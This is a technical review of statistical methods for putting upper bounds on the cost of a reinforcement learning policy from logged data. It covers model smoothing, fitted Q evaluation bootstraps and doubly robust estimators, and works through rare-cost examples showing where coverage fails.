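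The jump in this example is small (for the tenth state it is 0.0015, against a cost value of 0.25), and Kostrikov and Nachum do not work out the resulting coverage rate. So the theorem shows where the proof breaks down, but not how often intervals fail. The jump can be much larger in a small problem. In the earlier rare-cost example with a cautious default, the first logged use of the risky action B changes its estimated cost from 1 to 0 in 95% of cases. When there are finitely many states and actions, the premise of Theorem 1 only requires that each state-action pair the target policy visits has positive probability in the data. When states and actions are continuous, as in most robotics problems, the premise almost never holds.

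### Smoothing towards a prior

The jump disappears if the model blends from the default to the data gradually. Kostrikov and Nachum do this by mixing a fixed prior guess into every estimate. For costs the formula is

Ĉ_κ(s,a) = ( d(s,a) · ĉ(s,a) + κ · c_prior ) / ( d(s,a) + κ ),

where d(s,a) is the pair's share of the log, ĉ(s,a) is its average logged cost, c_prior is the prior guess and κ is a positive number that the user sets. They smooth the transition probabilities in the same way. In a log of 100 transitions, κ = 0.01 gives the prior the weight of one observation.

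Theorem 3 then restores validity without any premise about data support. But the interval is valid for the smoothed cost value, which is what the formula would give with unlimited data, and this differs from J_C(π). In the rare-cost example, B makes up 10% of the log and has a true expected cost of 0.05. With κ = 0.01 and a prior cost of 0, the smoothed value is

(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.11 = 0.045.

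As the log grows, the upper bound converges to 0.045. Its coverage of the smoothed value approaches 95%, while its coverage of the true cost falls to zero. Collecting more data does not reduce the prior's influence, because κ grows in proportion to the data.

A prior cost of 1 errs on the safe side and gives a smoothed value of 0.136. It also raises the percentile bound from 0 to 0.167 for the log in which all ten uses of B were harmless. The estimate for that log becomes 1/11, or 0.09, and the prior has more weight in resampled logs with fewer uses of B. The new bound is above the true cost of 0.05 but below the exact bound of 0.259. This gap matters because if B's true cost were 0.2, ten harmless uses in a row would still occur 11% of the time, and the bound of 0.167 would be too low each time.

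With neural networks, Kostrikov and Nachum replace the explicit prior with weight decay, which pushes the network's parameters towards zero during training. Weight decay also acts as a prior, but the network's structure determines what that prior predicts. That prediction need not be pessimistic, so the resulting bias could raise or lower an upper bound on cost.

### Adding noise to the rewards

Smoothing deals with gaps in the data, but the bootstrap still tends to understate the variation in small samples. To counter this, Kostrikov and Nachum keep every logged transition, with reward r, and add two copies of it to the dataset, one with reward r + η and one with r − η. They then draw resampled logs of the original size n from this enlarged dataset. The added copies leave the average reward unchanged and raise the variance of the rewards by ⅔η².

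Their experiments set η to 0.25 standard deviations of the observed rewards. This raises the variance of a single reward by about 4% and its standard deviation by about 2%, so in a one-step problem with a single action, the margin of the bound would grow by only about 2%. The noise can matter more in a problem with many states, because η is scaled to the standard deviation of rewards across the whole log. If a state-action pair has been logged only once, or always with the same reward, its estimated reward doesn't vary between ordinary resamples, but the added noise makes it vary.

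For costs, the weakness of this rule is that the noise depends on the variation already observed. If the log contains no costs, the standard deviation of the observed costs is 0, so η = 0.25 × 0 = 0 and the enlarged dataset is just three copies of the original. In the rare-cost example, the bound is therefore still 0 with the remedy for the 60% of logs without a harmful use of B. A single cost helps only a little. If one transition in 10,000 has a cost of 1, the standard deviation is 0.01 and η is 0.0025.

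Kostrikov and Nachum also give a noise level that they consider large enough to make up for the missing variation in general: at least √(3/2) · R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward. This level depends on the largest possible value, not the observed spread, so it does not vanish on a log of zeros, but it is large. In the one-step example, where γ is 0 and the largest cost is 1, η would be 1.22, and ten harmless uses of B would give an upper bound of roughly 0.5, twice the exact one. With γ = 0.99, η would be 122 times the largest cost of a single step. Based on their experiments, they judge much smaller noise to be good enough in practice, but no theorem supports this.

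### Simulating new logs instead of resampling

Theorem 1 also assumes independent transitions, although real logs consist of trajectories. Two later papers avoid this assumption for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their methods fit a model to the log and simulate entire new logs from it under the behaviour policy or an estimate of that policy. They then refit the model to each simulated log and re-evaluate the target policy. The simulation can join the beginning of one logged trajectory to the end of another, so it can use fragments and even a single long trajectory.

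Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that the coverage rate of such intervals approaches the nominal level if the data distribution gives positive probability to everything the target policy does. They tested the method on a slippery grid where falling off a cliff costs 50 and every other step costs 1. The target policy was close to optimal, and the behaviour policy sometimes acted at random. Over 100 repetitions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 72% of the time with 50 logged episodes, 86% with 100 and 88% with 200, and reached 95% only with 500. Resampling whole episodes did better on the small logs, with 93% coverage at 50 episodes, but its intervals were wider on average (944 against 687). Because the worst single penalty is only 50, these widths suggest that some intervals were enormous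 while others still missed the true value.

In *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains*, Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2026) allow the behaviour policy to change over time or depend on the past, but they require every state-action pair to keep recurring in the data and the influence of the starting state to fade quickly. Their test problem, RiverSwim, has six states in a row. A swimmer collects a small reward at one end and a reward of 10 at the other, which the current makes hard to reach. Su et al. repeated each experiment 1,000 times with nominal 95% intervals.

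With a log of one 50-step episode, intervals from resampling whole episodes never covered the true value, because every resampled log was a copy of the original. Simulating new logs did much better where data were plentiful. For a target policy that swims in each direction half the time, the percentile interval covered the value of the state at the easy end in 90% of repetitions, but covered the value of the state at the far end in only 23%. With 1,000 steps, both rates were above 95%.

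Neither percentile nor basic intervals had consistently better coverage. The behaviour policy swims towards the large reward 80% of the time. With 500 steps and a target policy identical to it, the percentile interval covered the value at the easy end in 96% of repetitions and the basic interval in 89%. For a target policy that mostly swims the other way, the percentile interval covered the value at the far end in 89% of repetitions and the basic interval in 96%.

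The most informative result for rare costs comes from the target policy that was identical to the behaviour policy. With 50 logged steps, the percentile interval's coverage rate was 43% in each of the first five states. This uniformity suggests a common cause, probably that the swimmer reached the large reward of 10 in only about 43% of the logs. A model fitted to any of the other logs cannot reach that reward, and neither can logs simulated from the model, so the whole interval is too low. This error is harmless for a lower bound on reward, but if the reward of 10 were a cost, more than half of the upper bounds would be too low.

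## Bootstrapping fitted Q evaluation

The validity proofs for bootstrapped models apply to problems small enough to list in a table. Most real logs record continuous quantities, such as a patient's blood pressure or a car's speed, so nearly every logged state occurs only once. Counting transitions is the best method for tabular problems, but unlike regression it does not generalise to unseen states, which is why *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) introduces fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) proved in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* that bootstrapping FQE gives asymptotically valid intervals when the regressions are linear and satisfy policy completeness, a demanding condition.

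### The recursion and the bound

FQE works backwards from the end of an episode. Let Q̂_h(s,a) be the estimated cost from step h onwards if the system is in state s, takes action a and then follows the target policy. No cost remains after the last step H, so Q̂_{H+1} = 0. For h = H, H−1, …, 1, the analyst computes a target for every logged transition (s, a, c, s′),

y = c + γ Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′) Q̂_{h+1}(s′,a′),

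and fits Q̂_h to these targets by least squares within a chosen class of functions F. The estimate Ĵ is the average of Q̂_1 over the starting states and the target policy's first actions.

The first regression predicts the cost of one step, the second predicts the cost of two steps, and so on. Each regression uses every logged transition, whichever step it came from, so the environment must behave the same way at every step. The recursion does not use the behaviour policy, so that policy can be unknown. Hao and colleagues set γ to 1.

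To obtain an upper bound, the analyst resamples whole episodes, reruns all H regressions on each resampled log and records the difference Ĵ* − Ĵ between the new estimate and the original. If q is the 5% quantile of these differences, the 95% upper bound is Ĵ − q. Hao and colleagues call their interval a percentile interval, but it is the basic (reflected) version, whose upper bound was too low in the earlier example with five costs in 100 episodes.

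With a linear class, each prediction is a weighted sum of features φ(s,a), and FQE is equivalent to a learned model. Least squares produces a vector R̂ that predicts the one-step cost from the features and a matrix M̂ that predicts the next step's features. The estimate is

Ĵ = ν_1ᵀ (I + M̂ + M̂² + … + M̂^{H−1}) R̂,

where ν_1 is the average feature vector at the first step.

### What policy completeness requires

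Policy completeness requires the class F to contain the expected one-step cost. It also requires that, for every function f in F, the expected value of f at the next state, with the next action chosen by the target policy, is in F. Statisticians call such a class closed under the Bellman operator. A table meets both conditions because it can hold any function of its states and actions, but a class of straight lines may not meet them.

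Suppose F consists of all straight-line functions of a vehicle's speed v. Each step has cost 0.01v, and under the target policy the next speed is v²/10. A vehicle that starts at 10 stays at 10, so a two-step episode has cost 0.2. The regression for the second step recovers 0.01v exactly, but the regression for the first step has to fit 0.01v + 0.001v², which is a curve. If the logged speeds for the target policy's action range evenly from 0 to 10, the best line predicts 0.183 at speed 10. Resampling does not reveal this error, as with any wrong model class. With more data, the upper bound converges to 0.183, and the policy passes a limit of 0.19 even though its true cost is 0.2.

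Adding v² to the class fixes the two-step episode, but a third step would require v⁴, because each step squares the speed. Completeness is therefore harder to satisfy than the usual requirement that a model class contain the true model, because a larger class has more functions whose next-step expectations it must also contain.

Completeness matters even when F contains the true cost-to-go at every step. Suppose F consists of straight lines in a feature x, and every step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability regardless of x, so the true cost-to-go is a flat line. The target policy's action leaves x unchanged at 0 but moves it from 1 to 2, where it stays. The log contains this action only at x = 0 and x = 1, equally often. By chance, the average logged costs at those two points differ by a small amount e, so the last regression has slope e. The regression before it uses the line's value at x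 = 2 to predict the future cost from x = 1, which doubles the slope and adds e again. After 20 regressions, the slope is (2²⁰ − 1)e, about a million times e. With a million logged transitions, e is typically around 0.001, so the estimated cost of an episode starting at x = 1 is off by about 1,000, although no episode can cost more than 20.

In this second example the bootstrap reveals the problem, because the slope varies as much between resampled logs as between real ones. The resulting bound is useless but usually not too low. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, cite a proof that without completeness the required sample size can grow exponentially, unless the distribution-correction ratio is bounded everywhere. They consider a bounded ratio too restrictive an assumption, since the ratio is unbounded even for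 two normal distributions with the same variance and slightly different means. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) tries to remove the completeness condition by reweighting.

### The limiting distribution

The main theorem of Hao and colleagues assumes independent episodes of fixed length, a linear class that satisfies completeness, and a log that varies in every direction of the feature space. As the number of transitions N grows, √N(Ĵ − J_C(π)) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

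σ² = Σ_{h=1}^{H} Σ_{k=1}^{H} ν_hᵀ S⁻¹ Ω_{hk} S⁻¹ ν_k.

- ν_h is the average feature vector that the target policy encounters at step h.
- S is the average of φφᵀ over the log's distribution. Its inverse is large in directions that the log rarely contains.
- Ω_{hk} is the average of φφᵀε_hε_k over the same distribution, where ε_h is the prediction error that remains even with the true cost-to-go. It equals Q_h(s,a) minus the sum of the observed cost and the expected remaining cost from the observed next state.

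The formula is easier to read in an equivalent form. Define a weight w_h(s,a) = ν_hᵀS⁻¹φ(s,a). Then

σ² = E[ ( Σ_h w_h(s,a) ε_h )² ],

where the expectation is over a random logged transition. If each state-action pair has its own feature, w_h is the distribution-correction ratio for step h. A transition thus contributes most when the target policy visits it much more often than the log does and its outcome is hard to predict. The terms with h ≠ k appear because the same transition enters all H regressions, which makes their errors related.

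In the earlier rare-cost example, the target policy always takes action B, which makes up 10% of the log and has a 5% chance of costing 1. The weight is 10 for B and 0 for A, and the prediction error for B has variance 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. This gives σ² = 0.1 × 10² × 0.0475 = 0.475, so with 100 episodes the standard error is √(0.475/100) = 0.069. A normal distribution with that standard error and a mean of 0.05 has 23% of its probability below zero. The actual estimates are never negative, and with ten uses of B they are exactly 0 in 60% of logs. The limiting distribution is therefore a poor approximation with 100 episodes, but it becomes reasonable with 10,000, when the standard error is 0.007.

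In a second theorem, Hao and colleagues prove that, given the log, the bootstrap difference √N(Ĵ* − Ĵ) approaches the same normal distribution, with variance σ². The interval's coverage rate therefore approaches its nominal level. The proof uses the equivalence with a learned model. Ĵ is a polynomial in the entries of M̂ and R̂, so it varies smoothly with them. They also show that no unbiased estimator can have a variance below σ² under the same conditions, so in large samples the interval is about as narrow as a valid one can be.

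Kostrikov and Nachum needed a minimum probability in the log for every state-action pair that the target policy visits. Here the log only has to vary in every direction of the feature space, which is a much weaker condition. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of transitions needed for this depends on the number of features and the length of an episode, not on the number of states. But the log may then lack situations that the target policy visits, as it lacked x = 2 in the example above, and only completeness justifies extrapolating to them.

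### Resampling episodes or transitions

Hao and colleagues resample whole episodes, as Hanna and colleagues did, to keep dependent steps together. A small example shows what can go wrong when those steps are separated. Suppose one delivery robot in ten has a loose wheel, which causes a cost of 1 at each of the episode's ten steps. The log doesn't record the loose wheel, and the other robots have no costs. An episode then costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so the cost value is 1 and the standard deviation of an episode's cost is 3.

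The target policy produced a log of 100 such episodes. Since no recorded feature separates the robots, FQE estimates the cost value as ten times the average logged cost, with a true standard error of 3/√100 = 0.3. Resampling the 1,000 transitions separately treats the ten costs of one faulty robot as independent. The apparent standard error is only 10 × 0.3/√1000 = 0.095, and a nominal 95% bound covers the true value about 68% of the time. Resampling whole episodes keeps the ten costs together and gives the right standard error on average.

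Hao and colleagues tested both bootstraps on Cliff Walking, the slippery cliff grid that Wang and colleagues later used, with a near-optimal policy as both the behaviour and target policy. They compared the true distribution of FQE's errors with the two bootstrap distributions, using 10,000 draws for each. The episode bootstrap matched the true distribution closely, but the transition bootstrap was highly irregular. They conclude that resampling transitions is inconsistent: it gives the wrong distribution even with unlimited data.

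However, the error here was in the opposite direction from the one in the robot example. In a further comparison, the interval on Cliff Walking was 0.70 wide for the true distribution, 0.66 for the episode bootstrap and 0.94 for the transition bootstrap. On a second task, in which a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, the widths were 1.33, 1.28 and 2.08, in the same order.

Later results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this excess width disappears as the log grows. They tested their version of Cliff Walking, again with the target policy producing the log, and the nominal 90% intervals had the following average widths.

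| Logged episodes | Resampling episodes | Resampling transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.0 | 79.2 |
| 50 | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Hao and colleagues describe their comparison as already asymptotic, with millions of episodes. But if interval widths kept shrinking with the square root of the sample size, a million episodes would give a width of about 0.06 on the task of Wang and colleagues. That is less than a tenth of the 0.70 reported, so the comparison probably used a much smaller log.

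The variance formula may explain the agreement in large samples. It has no covariances between different transitions, because each prediction error averages zero given everything that happened before it. The states in an episode are strongly dependent, but the errors are uncorrelated, so treating transitions as independent gives the same σ² in the limit. This argument requires completeness and a recorded state that contains everything relevant to the future. The robot example violates the second requirement, because one costly step makes further costly steps more likely.

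The excess width in small samples may come from loops. A walker that bumps into the edge of the grid stays in the same square. Resampling individual transitions can keep this bump but drop the step by which the walker later left the square, so the fitted policy gets stuck there and accumulates penalties. Resampling whole episodes avoids this because each episode includes the rest of the route. Resampling episodes is therefore the better choice for small logs and for logs that leave out something persistent, although dependence alone does not make transition resampling wrong.

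### Saving computation by subsampling

Each bootstrap estimate requires H new regressions, which is slow on a large log. Hao and colleagues reduce the work by using fewer distinct episodes. If the log has K episodes, the subset size is s = K^γ, where γ is a tuning constant between 0 and 1, not the discount factor. Each of the B rounds has four steps.

1. Draw s different episodes from the log without replacement.
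2. Run FQE on this subset.
3. Draw K episodes with replacement from the subset and run FQE on them.
4. Record the second estimate minus the first.

The quantiles of the B differences replace those of Ĵ* − Ĵ. Step 3 draws K episodes rather than s so that the differences have the spread appropriate to the full log. Only s of the episodes are distinct, so the regressions can process each one once, weighted by how often it was drawn. According to the paper, the part of the running time that depends on the size of the log then grows like K^{2γ} instead of K². With 10,000 episodes and γ = 0.5, each round uses only 100 distinct episodes. In the paper's Cliff Walking experiments, values of γ above 0.5 were relatively safe.

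Small subsets can make the upper bound too low when costs are rare. Suppose the target policy produced 10,000 one-step episodes, of which ten had a cost of 1, so Ĵ = 0.001. A subset of 100 contains none of the ten about 90% of the time, and the recorded difference is then exactly 0. The difference is negative in slightly less than half of the remaining rounds, or under 5% of all rounds. The 5% quantile of the differences is therefore 0, and the nominal 95% upper bound equals the estimate. That estimate is too low in nearly half of all logs. The ordinary bootstrap gives a bound of 0.0015 on the same log.

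### What the experiments measured

On Cliff Walking, Hao and colleagues again evaluated a near-optimal policy. The behaviour policy was the same policy, a version of it that acted at random 10% of the time, or a softer version that chose better actions more often. They built nominal 90% intervals from 100 bootstrap estimates and compared them with the interval from the true error distribution.

Coverage approached 90% as the number of episodes grew, and the bootstrap intervals came close in width to the true distribution's interval. They were much narrower than intervals from concentration inequalities. Coverage was too low with ten episodes, and the paper recommends the bootstrap for logs of more than 50 episodes. Its estimates of variance and of the correlation between two policies' errors are averages over 200 trials, but it does not state how many simulated logs were used to compute the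 coverage rates.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in 100 repetitions. With ten episodes from the target policy, nominal 90% intervals from the episode bootstrap covered the true value 81% of the time. When a different policy produced the log, coverage was 90% with 50 episodes, but the average width was 470. The width fell to 37 with 100 episodes and 4.6 with 200. So a log of about 50 episodes may be enough for coverage but far too small for a useful bound.

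These rates are for two-sided intervals. The upper end of a 90% interval is a 95% upper bound only if the interval misses equally often on each side. When large costs are rare, most of the intervals that miss are likely to lie below the true cost, so the upper end can be too low up to 10% of the time.

Hao and colleagues also tested a continuous task, Mountain Car with added random forces, using 400 radial basis functions as features. Each function peaks at one combination of position and speed and fades with distance. The behaviour policy acted at random 10% of the time. The bootstrap intervals covered the true value well and were again much narrower than a concentration-based interval built on the same linear FQE. These 400 functions do not guarantee completeness, so the result suggests that a good approximation to completeness can be enough on an easy task.

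The third task was a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which a policy chooses among antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation. The reward is 1 if the patient is discharged and −1 if the patient reaches a life-critical state. FQE used a three-layer neural network, and the behaviour policy acted at random 15% of the time. Plots show joint confidence regions for two target policies with 100, 300 and 500 episodes, next to the policies' true values. One target policy had the same 15% randomness as the behaviour policy and was therefore easy to evaluate. The estimated correlation between two policies' errors fell as the policies became less similar, as expected. But plots of a few regions cannot establish a coverage rate, and the theorems cover only linear function classes, so the sepsis results illustrate the method but do not validate it for neural networks.

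### Neural networks and dependent data

Zhang and colleagues extended both theorems from linear classes to smooth functions with a fixed number of parameters, which are closer to neural networks. They still assume completeness and resample whole episodes. They also require the function to have three continuous derivatives, the best parameters to be unique, and a matrix of derivatives at those parameters to be invertible.

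Ordinary networks do not fit these conditions well. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so the best parameters are not unique unless the analyst restricts them. Large networks often have further redundant parameters, which make the matrix singular. The common ReLU activation, which the first layer of the sepsis network used, has a kink at zero, so it lacks the required derivatives. Even where the conditions hold, the finite-sample error bound contains a constant that Zhang and colleagues cannot compute without stronger assumptions.

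The theorem also assumes that each regression finds its exact minimum, but in practice training is approximate. *DT²* (2026), which uses FQE to rank policies, trains each network for 200 passes through the data, updates the network that supplies the targets every five passes, and clips large gradients to limit the size of each correction. Two such runs on the same log can give different estimates because of their random starting points, and the limiting variance σ² does not include this variation.

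Clipping gradients may also bias the fitted cost when costs are rare. *DT²* rescales rewards to unit variance, and the same rescaling would turn a cost of 1 that occurs once in 10,000 transitions into about 100. With batches of 1,024 transitions, as in *DT²*, only about a tenth of the batches contain such a cost, and they produce by far the largest gradients. Clipping those gradients would tend to make the fitted cost too low, on every resampled log as well as on the original.

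Recent work on inference accounts for dependence between transitions but not for neural networks. Wang and colleagues prove their results for the tabular setting. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs confidence intervals from a stream of dependent observations, including intervals that remain valid however often the analyst checks them. But these intervals are for quantiles of the total reward rather than its expected value, and the paper leaves continuous states and function approximation to future research. No proof yet covers nominal 95% upper bounds from FQE with the neural networks and training methods in common use.

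## Intervals around doubly robust cost estimates

A doubly robust estimator can correct errors in a fitted cost function that the bootstrap would not detect, if the log contains the actions that the target policy takes. The estimate averages one number per trajectory, so an upper bound follows directly from its standard error.

### The estimator and its correction term

Let Q̂_t(s,a) be the fitted cost from step t onwards under the target policy, and let V̂_t(s) be its average over the actions that the target policy would choose in state s. The single-step weight ρ_t is the importance weight for the action at step t alone. Jiang and Li work backwards through a trajectory of H steps, starting from D_{H+1} = 0:

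D_t = V̂_t(s_t) + ρ_t ( c_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂_t(s_t,a_t) ).

The trajectory's contribution is D_1, and the estimate Ĵ is the average contribution over all n trajectories. Unrolling the recursion gives

D_1 = V̂_1(s_1) + Σ_{t=1}^{H} γ^{t−1} ρ_{1:t} e_t,

e_t = c_t + γV̂_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Q̂_t(s_t,a_t),

where ρ_{1:t} is the product of the first t single-step weights. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equivalent formula that also covers episodes without a fixed maximum length.

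The first term, V̂_1(s_1), is the direct-method estimate. The correction term is a weighted sum of the one-step prediction errors e_t, which average zero if the fitted function is right. If it is wrong, the weighted sum equals, on average, the gap between the true cost and the direct estimate. This is because ρ_t Q̂_t(s_t,a_t) equals V̂_t(s_t) on average, so the prediction that each error subtracts cancels the one that the previous error added, leaving only the importance-weighted costs.

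For example, suppose an episode has one step, the target policy always takes action B, and the behaviour policy takes B half the time. B's expected cost is 0.3, but the fitted function predicts 0.1. Half the episodes have weight 2 and an average error of 0.2, and the rest have weight 0. The average correction is ½ × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2, which raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.3.

Jiang and Li's variance formula separates the variance due to error in Q̂ from the variance due to randomness in the environment. A better Q̂ reduces only the first part, which is small when costs are rare. In the earlier rare-cost example, the target policy always takes B, the behaviour policy takes it 10% of the time, and B has a 5% chance of costing 1. With Q̂ = 0, which turns the doubly robust estimator into plain importance weighting, the variance of a contribution is 0.4975. A perfect Q̂ lowers it only to 0.475,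 because nearly all the variance comes from whether a given use of B is costly. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than theirs with a perfect Q̂, if the analyst assumes only that actions and outcomes are discrete.

Thomas and Brunskill's weighted version divides each weight ρ_{1:t} by the sum of all trajectories' weights at step t, instead of by n. The weights at each step then sum to 1, so one trajectory with a very large weight cannot push the estimate far beyond any possible cost. This reduces the variance but introduces bias in small logs. Thomas and Brunskill accept the bias because unbiasedness matters most for exact confidence bounds, which often need an impractical amount of data.

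### The normal-approximation bound

Let s be the standard deviation of the n contributions. The nominal 95% upper bound is

U = Ĵ + 1.645 · s/√n.

Since the contributions are independent and bounded, Hoeffding's inequality also gives a bound that holds at every sample size, but Jiang and Li note that such strict intervals are usually too pessimistic. In the rare-cost example with 100 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.22 to the estimate, more than any episode can cost. The normal approximation adds about 0.11 if s is close to its true value.

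On a log without costs, s can be far too small, by an amount that depends on Q̂. When all ten uses of B were harmless, a fitted cost of 0 gives the same bound of 0 as before. If the analyst instead sets B's cost to its maximum of 1, the 90 episodes with action A each contribute 1, and the ten with B each contribute 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. The average is still 0, but the standard error is 0.3 and the bound is 0.49, which is looser than the exact bound of 0.259 but well above the true cost of 0.05.

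This pessimistic choice is equivalent to the earlier trick of replacing a cost C with the return 1 − C. In a one-step problem, importance weighting of 1 − C gives exactly the same numbers as a doubly robust estimate with a fitted cost of 1. Jiang and Li tried a similar constant on Mountain Car, setting Q̂ to the worst possible remaining reward. This crude guess was still more accurate than importance weighting most of the time. But pessimism widens the interval when costs are rare. In the example, it raises the typical margin at 100 episodes from 0.11 to 0.48.

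Jiang and Li also used the reward version of the normal bound to select policies on Mountain Car. They picked the candidate with the highest estimate minus C standard errors, or kept the behaviour policy if no candidate's bound exceeded that policy's value. With mostly good candidates, the doubly robust bound led to much larger improvements than importance weighting. They then trained candidates to perform as badly as possible. Both methods became less safe as C fell, and with 5,000 trajectories the doubly robust bound was at least as safe as importance weighting at the same C. The experiment measured the value of the selected policies, but not how often the bound held.

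### Sample splitting and the premises

The fitted function must come from different data than the trajectories it is compared with. A flexible network can memorise every regression target in a log, which makes every e_t 0 on that log. The correction is then 0, and the standard error reflects only differences between starting states. Jiang and Li therefore fit Q̂ on one part of the log and compute the contributions on the other. To avoid wasting data, they also divide the log into k parts, compute the contributions for each part with a function fitted to the other parts, and average the results. The target policy must also come from separate data.

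If the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities and splits the sample, the estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however bad Q̂ is. The normal bound then requires overlap, meaning that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy takes. It also requires the contributions to have a finite variance and to be numerous enough for their average to be roughly normal.

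When the analyst has to estimate the weights as well, the bound also requires the weights and Q̂ to be accurate enough that the bias shrinks faster than the standard error, which falls like 1/√n. The bias is roughly the error in the weights multiplied by the error in Q̂. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), the bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error. With 10,000 trajectories, two errors of 0.1 give a bias of about 0.01, and 1/√n is also 0.01. If the bias makes the cost estimate one standard error too low, a nominal 95% upper bound covers the true cost only 74% of the time.

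A doubly robust estimate converges to the true cost if either the weights or the fitted function converges to the truth, but a valid interval around the estimate generally needs both to be fairly accurate, so the name can mislead.

### When no trajectory matches the target policy

Overlap at each step does not guarantee that the log supports a long episode. Suppose the target policy for a vehicle always accelerates, and the behaviour policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability. A trajectory's weight doubles each time the vehicle accelerates and falls to zero for the rest of the episode once the vehicle brakes. A log of 1,000 trajectories looks like this:

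| Step | Expected trajectories that still match | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 2,048 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 32,768 |

Now suppose the vehicle always skids when it accelerates for the eleventh time in a row, and that this skid has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost. The target policy's cost value is 1. The fitted function was fitted with almost no data at such speeds and predicts a cost of 0. In 61% of logs, no trajectory matches the target policy for eleven steps. Every contribution is then 0, so the estimate, the standard error and the nominal 95% bound are also 0.

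In the other 39% of logs, at least one trajectory contributes 2,048. The estimate is then at least 2.05 and the bound at least 5.4, although no episode can cost more than 1. The bound is therefore either too low or useless, and its coverage rate is 39%. If the first few steps also had small random costs, the standard error would be positive and might look reassuring, but it would measure only the uncertainty about those steps, and the estimate of later costs would still come from the model alone.

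The weighted estimator improves estimates from logs that contain a match. A single matching trajectory gets a weight of 1 instead of 2,048, which gives the correct estimate of 1. The estimator does not help when no trajectory matches, because all the weights at that step are zero. Collecting more data is slow, since a log needs about 61,000 trajectories to contain 30 that match for eleven steps, and each further step doubles that number.

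An analyst can detect the problem by counting how many trajectories still have a positive weight at each step. A pessimistic fitted function makes the bound safe. If Q̂ assigns the maximum cost of 1 to speeds that the log hardly contains, every contribution in the example is 1, and the bound is also 1.

### Bootstrapping the weighted estimator

Hanna and colleagues combine the weighted doubly robust estimator with the percentile bootstrap. They fit one dynamics model to the whole log and use it to compute Q̂ and V̂ once. They then resample the trajectories 2,000 times and recompute the weighted estimate for each resampled log, always with the same fitted functions. Refitting the model for every resample was possible but would have taken a lot of computation.

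The spread of the 2,000 estimates therefore includes variation in the corrections and the starting states, but not the variation from fitting the model. This omission matters little when many trajectories match the target policy, because the correction compensates for the model's errors. When none match, all the variation comes from fitting the model, so the spread misses it entirely. In the vehicle example, every resample of a log without a match gives the model's prediction of 0.

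The procedure also skips sample splitting, so it fits and corrects the model with the same trajectories. A linear regression with few coefficients, such as the one Hanna and colleagues used on CliffWorld, can't memorise a log of reasonable size. A large neural network could, which would make the corrections much too small.

On Mountain Car, the doubly robust bootstrap gave about the same average lower bound on reward as the model-based bootstrap, and its error rate was also far below the permitted 5%. On CliffWorld, its error rate was close to 5%, though this estimate again comes from only 100 repetitions. Both methods reached a tight bound with less data than bootstraps of importance weighting alone.

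The CliffWorld test with a wrong model shows the main advantage of the correction. The purely model-based bound settled at the wrong value, whereas the weighted doubly robust estimator converges to the true value with enough data, whatever the model predicts. Until the log was fairly large, however, the wrong model made the doubly robust bound looser than one from weighted importance sampling, which uses no model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that errors in the fitted values increased the variance. Such errors can easily add variance when costs are rare, because the true expected costs are close to 0 and a fitted cost of 0 is already a good guess.

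### The pull toward the behaviour policy

The bias of the weighted estimator is more dangerous than its extra variance. A lone trajectory always has a normalised weight of 1, however unlikely it would be under the target policy. When the log contains a single trajectory, the weighted estimate is therefore an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value, and it moves toward the target policy's value as the log grows (Thomas and Brunskill).

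Their formula implies that this pull is strongest when the model fails to capture how the behaviour and target policies differ. For one trajectory in a one-step problem, the estimate is V̂(s) + c − Q̂(s,a). If Q̂ is 0 everywhere, the estimate is the logged cost, which averages to the behaviour policy's expected cost. If Q̂ is correct, c − Q̂(s,a) averages to zero, and the estimate averages to the target policy's expected cost.

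Hanna and colleagues warn that a lower bound on reward can be too high if the behaviour policy is better than the target policy. Similarly, an upper bound on cost can be too low if the behaviour policy is safer than the target policy. This is common because a cautious policy often produces the log for a more ambitious successor. Suppose the behaviour policy has a cost of 5, the target policy has a cost of 34, and the limit is 25. With a small log and an uninformative model, the average estimate can lie anywhere between 5 and 34, so the target policy may well pass. If the target policy is safer than the behaviour policy, the estimate is pulled towards the behaviour policy's higher cost and the bound is too high, which is harmless.

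Hanna and colleagues point out that the pull is also harmless when the only question is whether the target policy improves on the behaviour policy, because the estimate does not cross the behaviour policy's value. That argument does not extend to a fixed cost limit. In the example, an upper bound of 20 correctly suggests that the target policy may cost more than the behaviour policy, but wrongly implies that the cost is below 25.

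### Deeply-debiased intervals

Multiplying weights over many steps is what makes long episodes so difficult. The alternative is to weight each transition by an estimated distribution-correction ratio ω̂(s,a):

Ĵ = (average of V̂ over starting states) + 1/((1−γ)N) · Σ ω̂(s,a) ( c + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a) ),

where the sum runs over all N logged transitions. This doesn't help the vehicle, which can reach its top speed only by accelerating ten times in a row. But if many different routes lead to the same states, the ratio can stay moderate even in long episodes.

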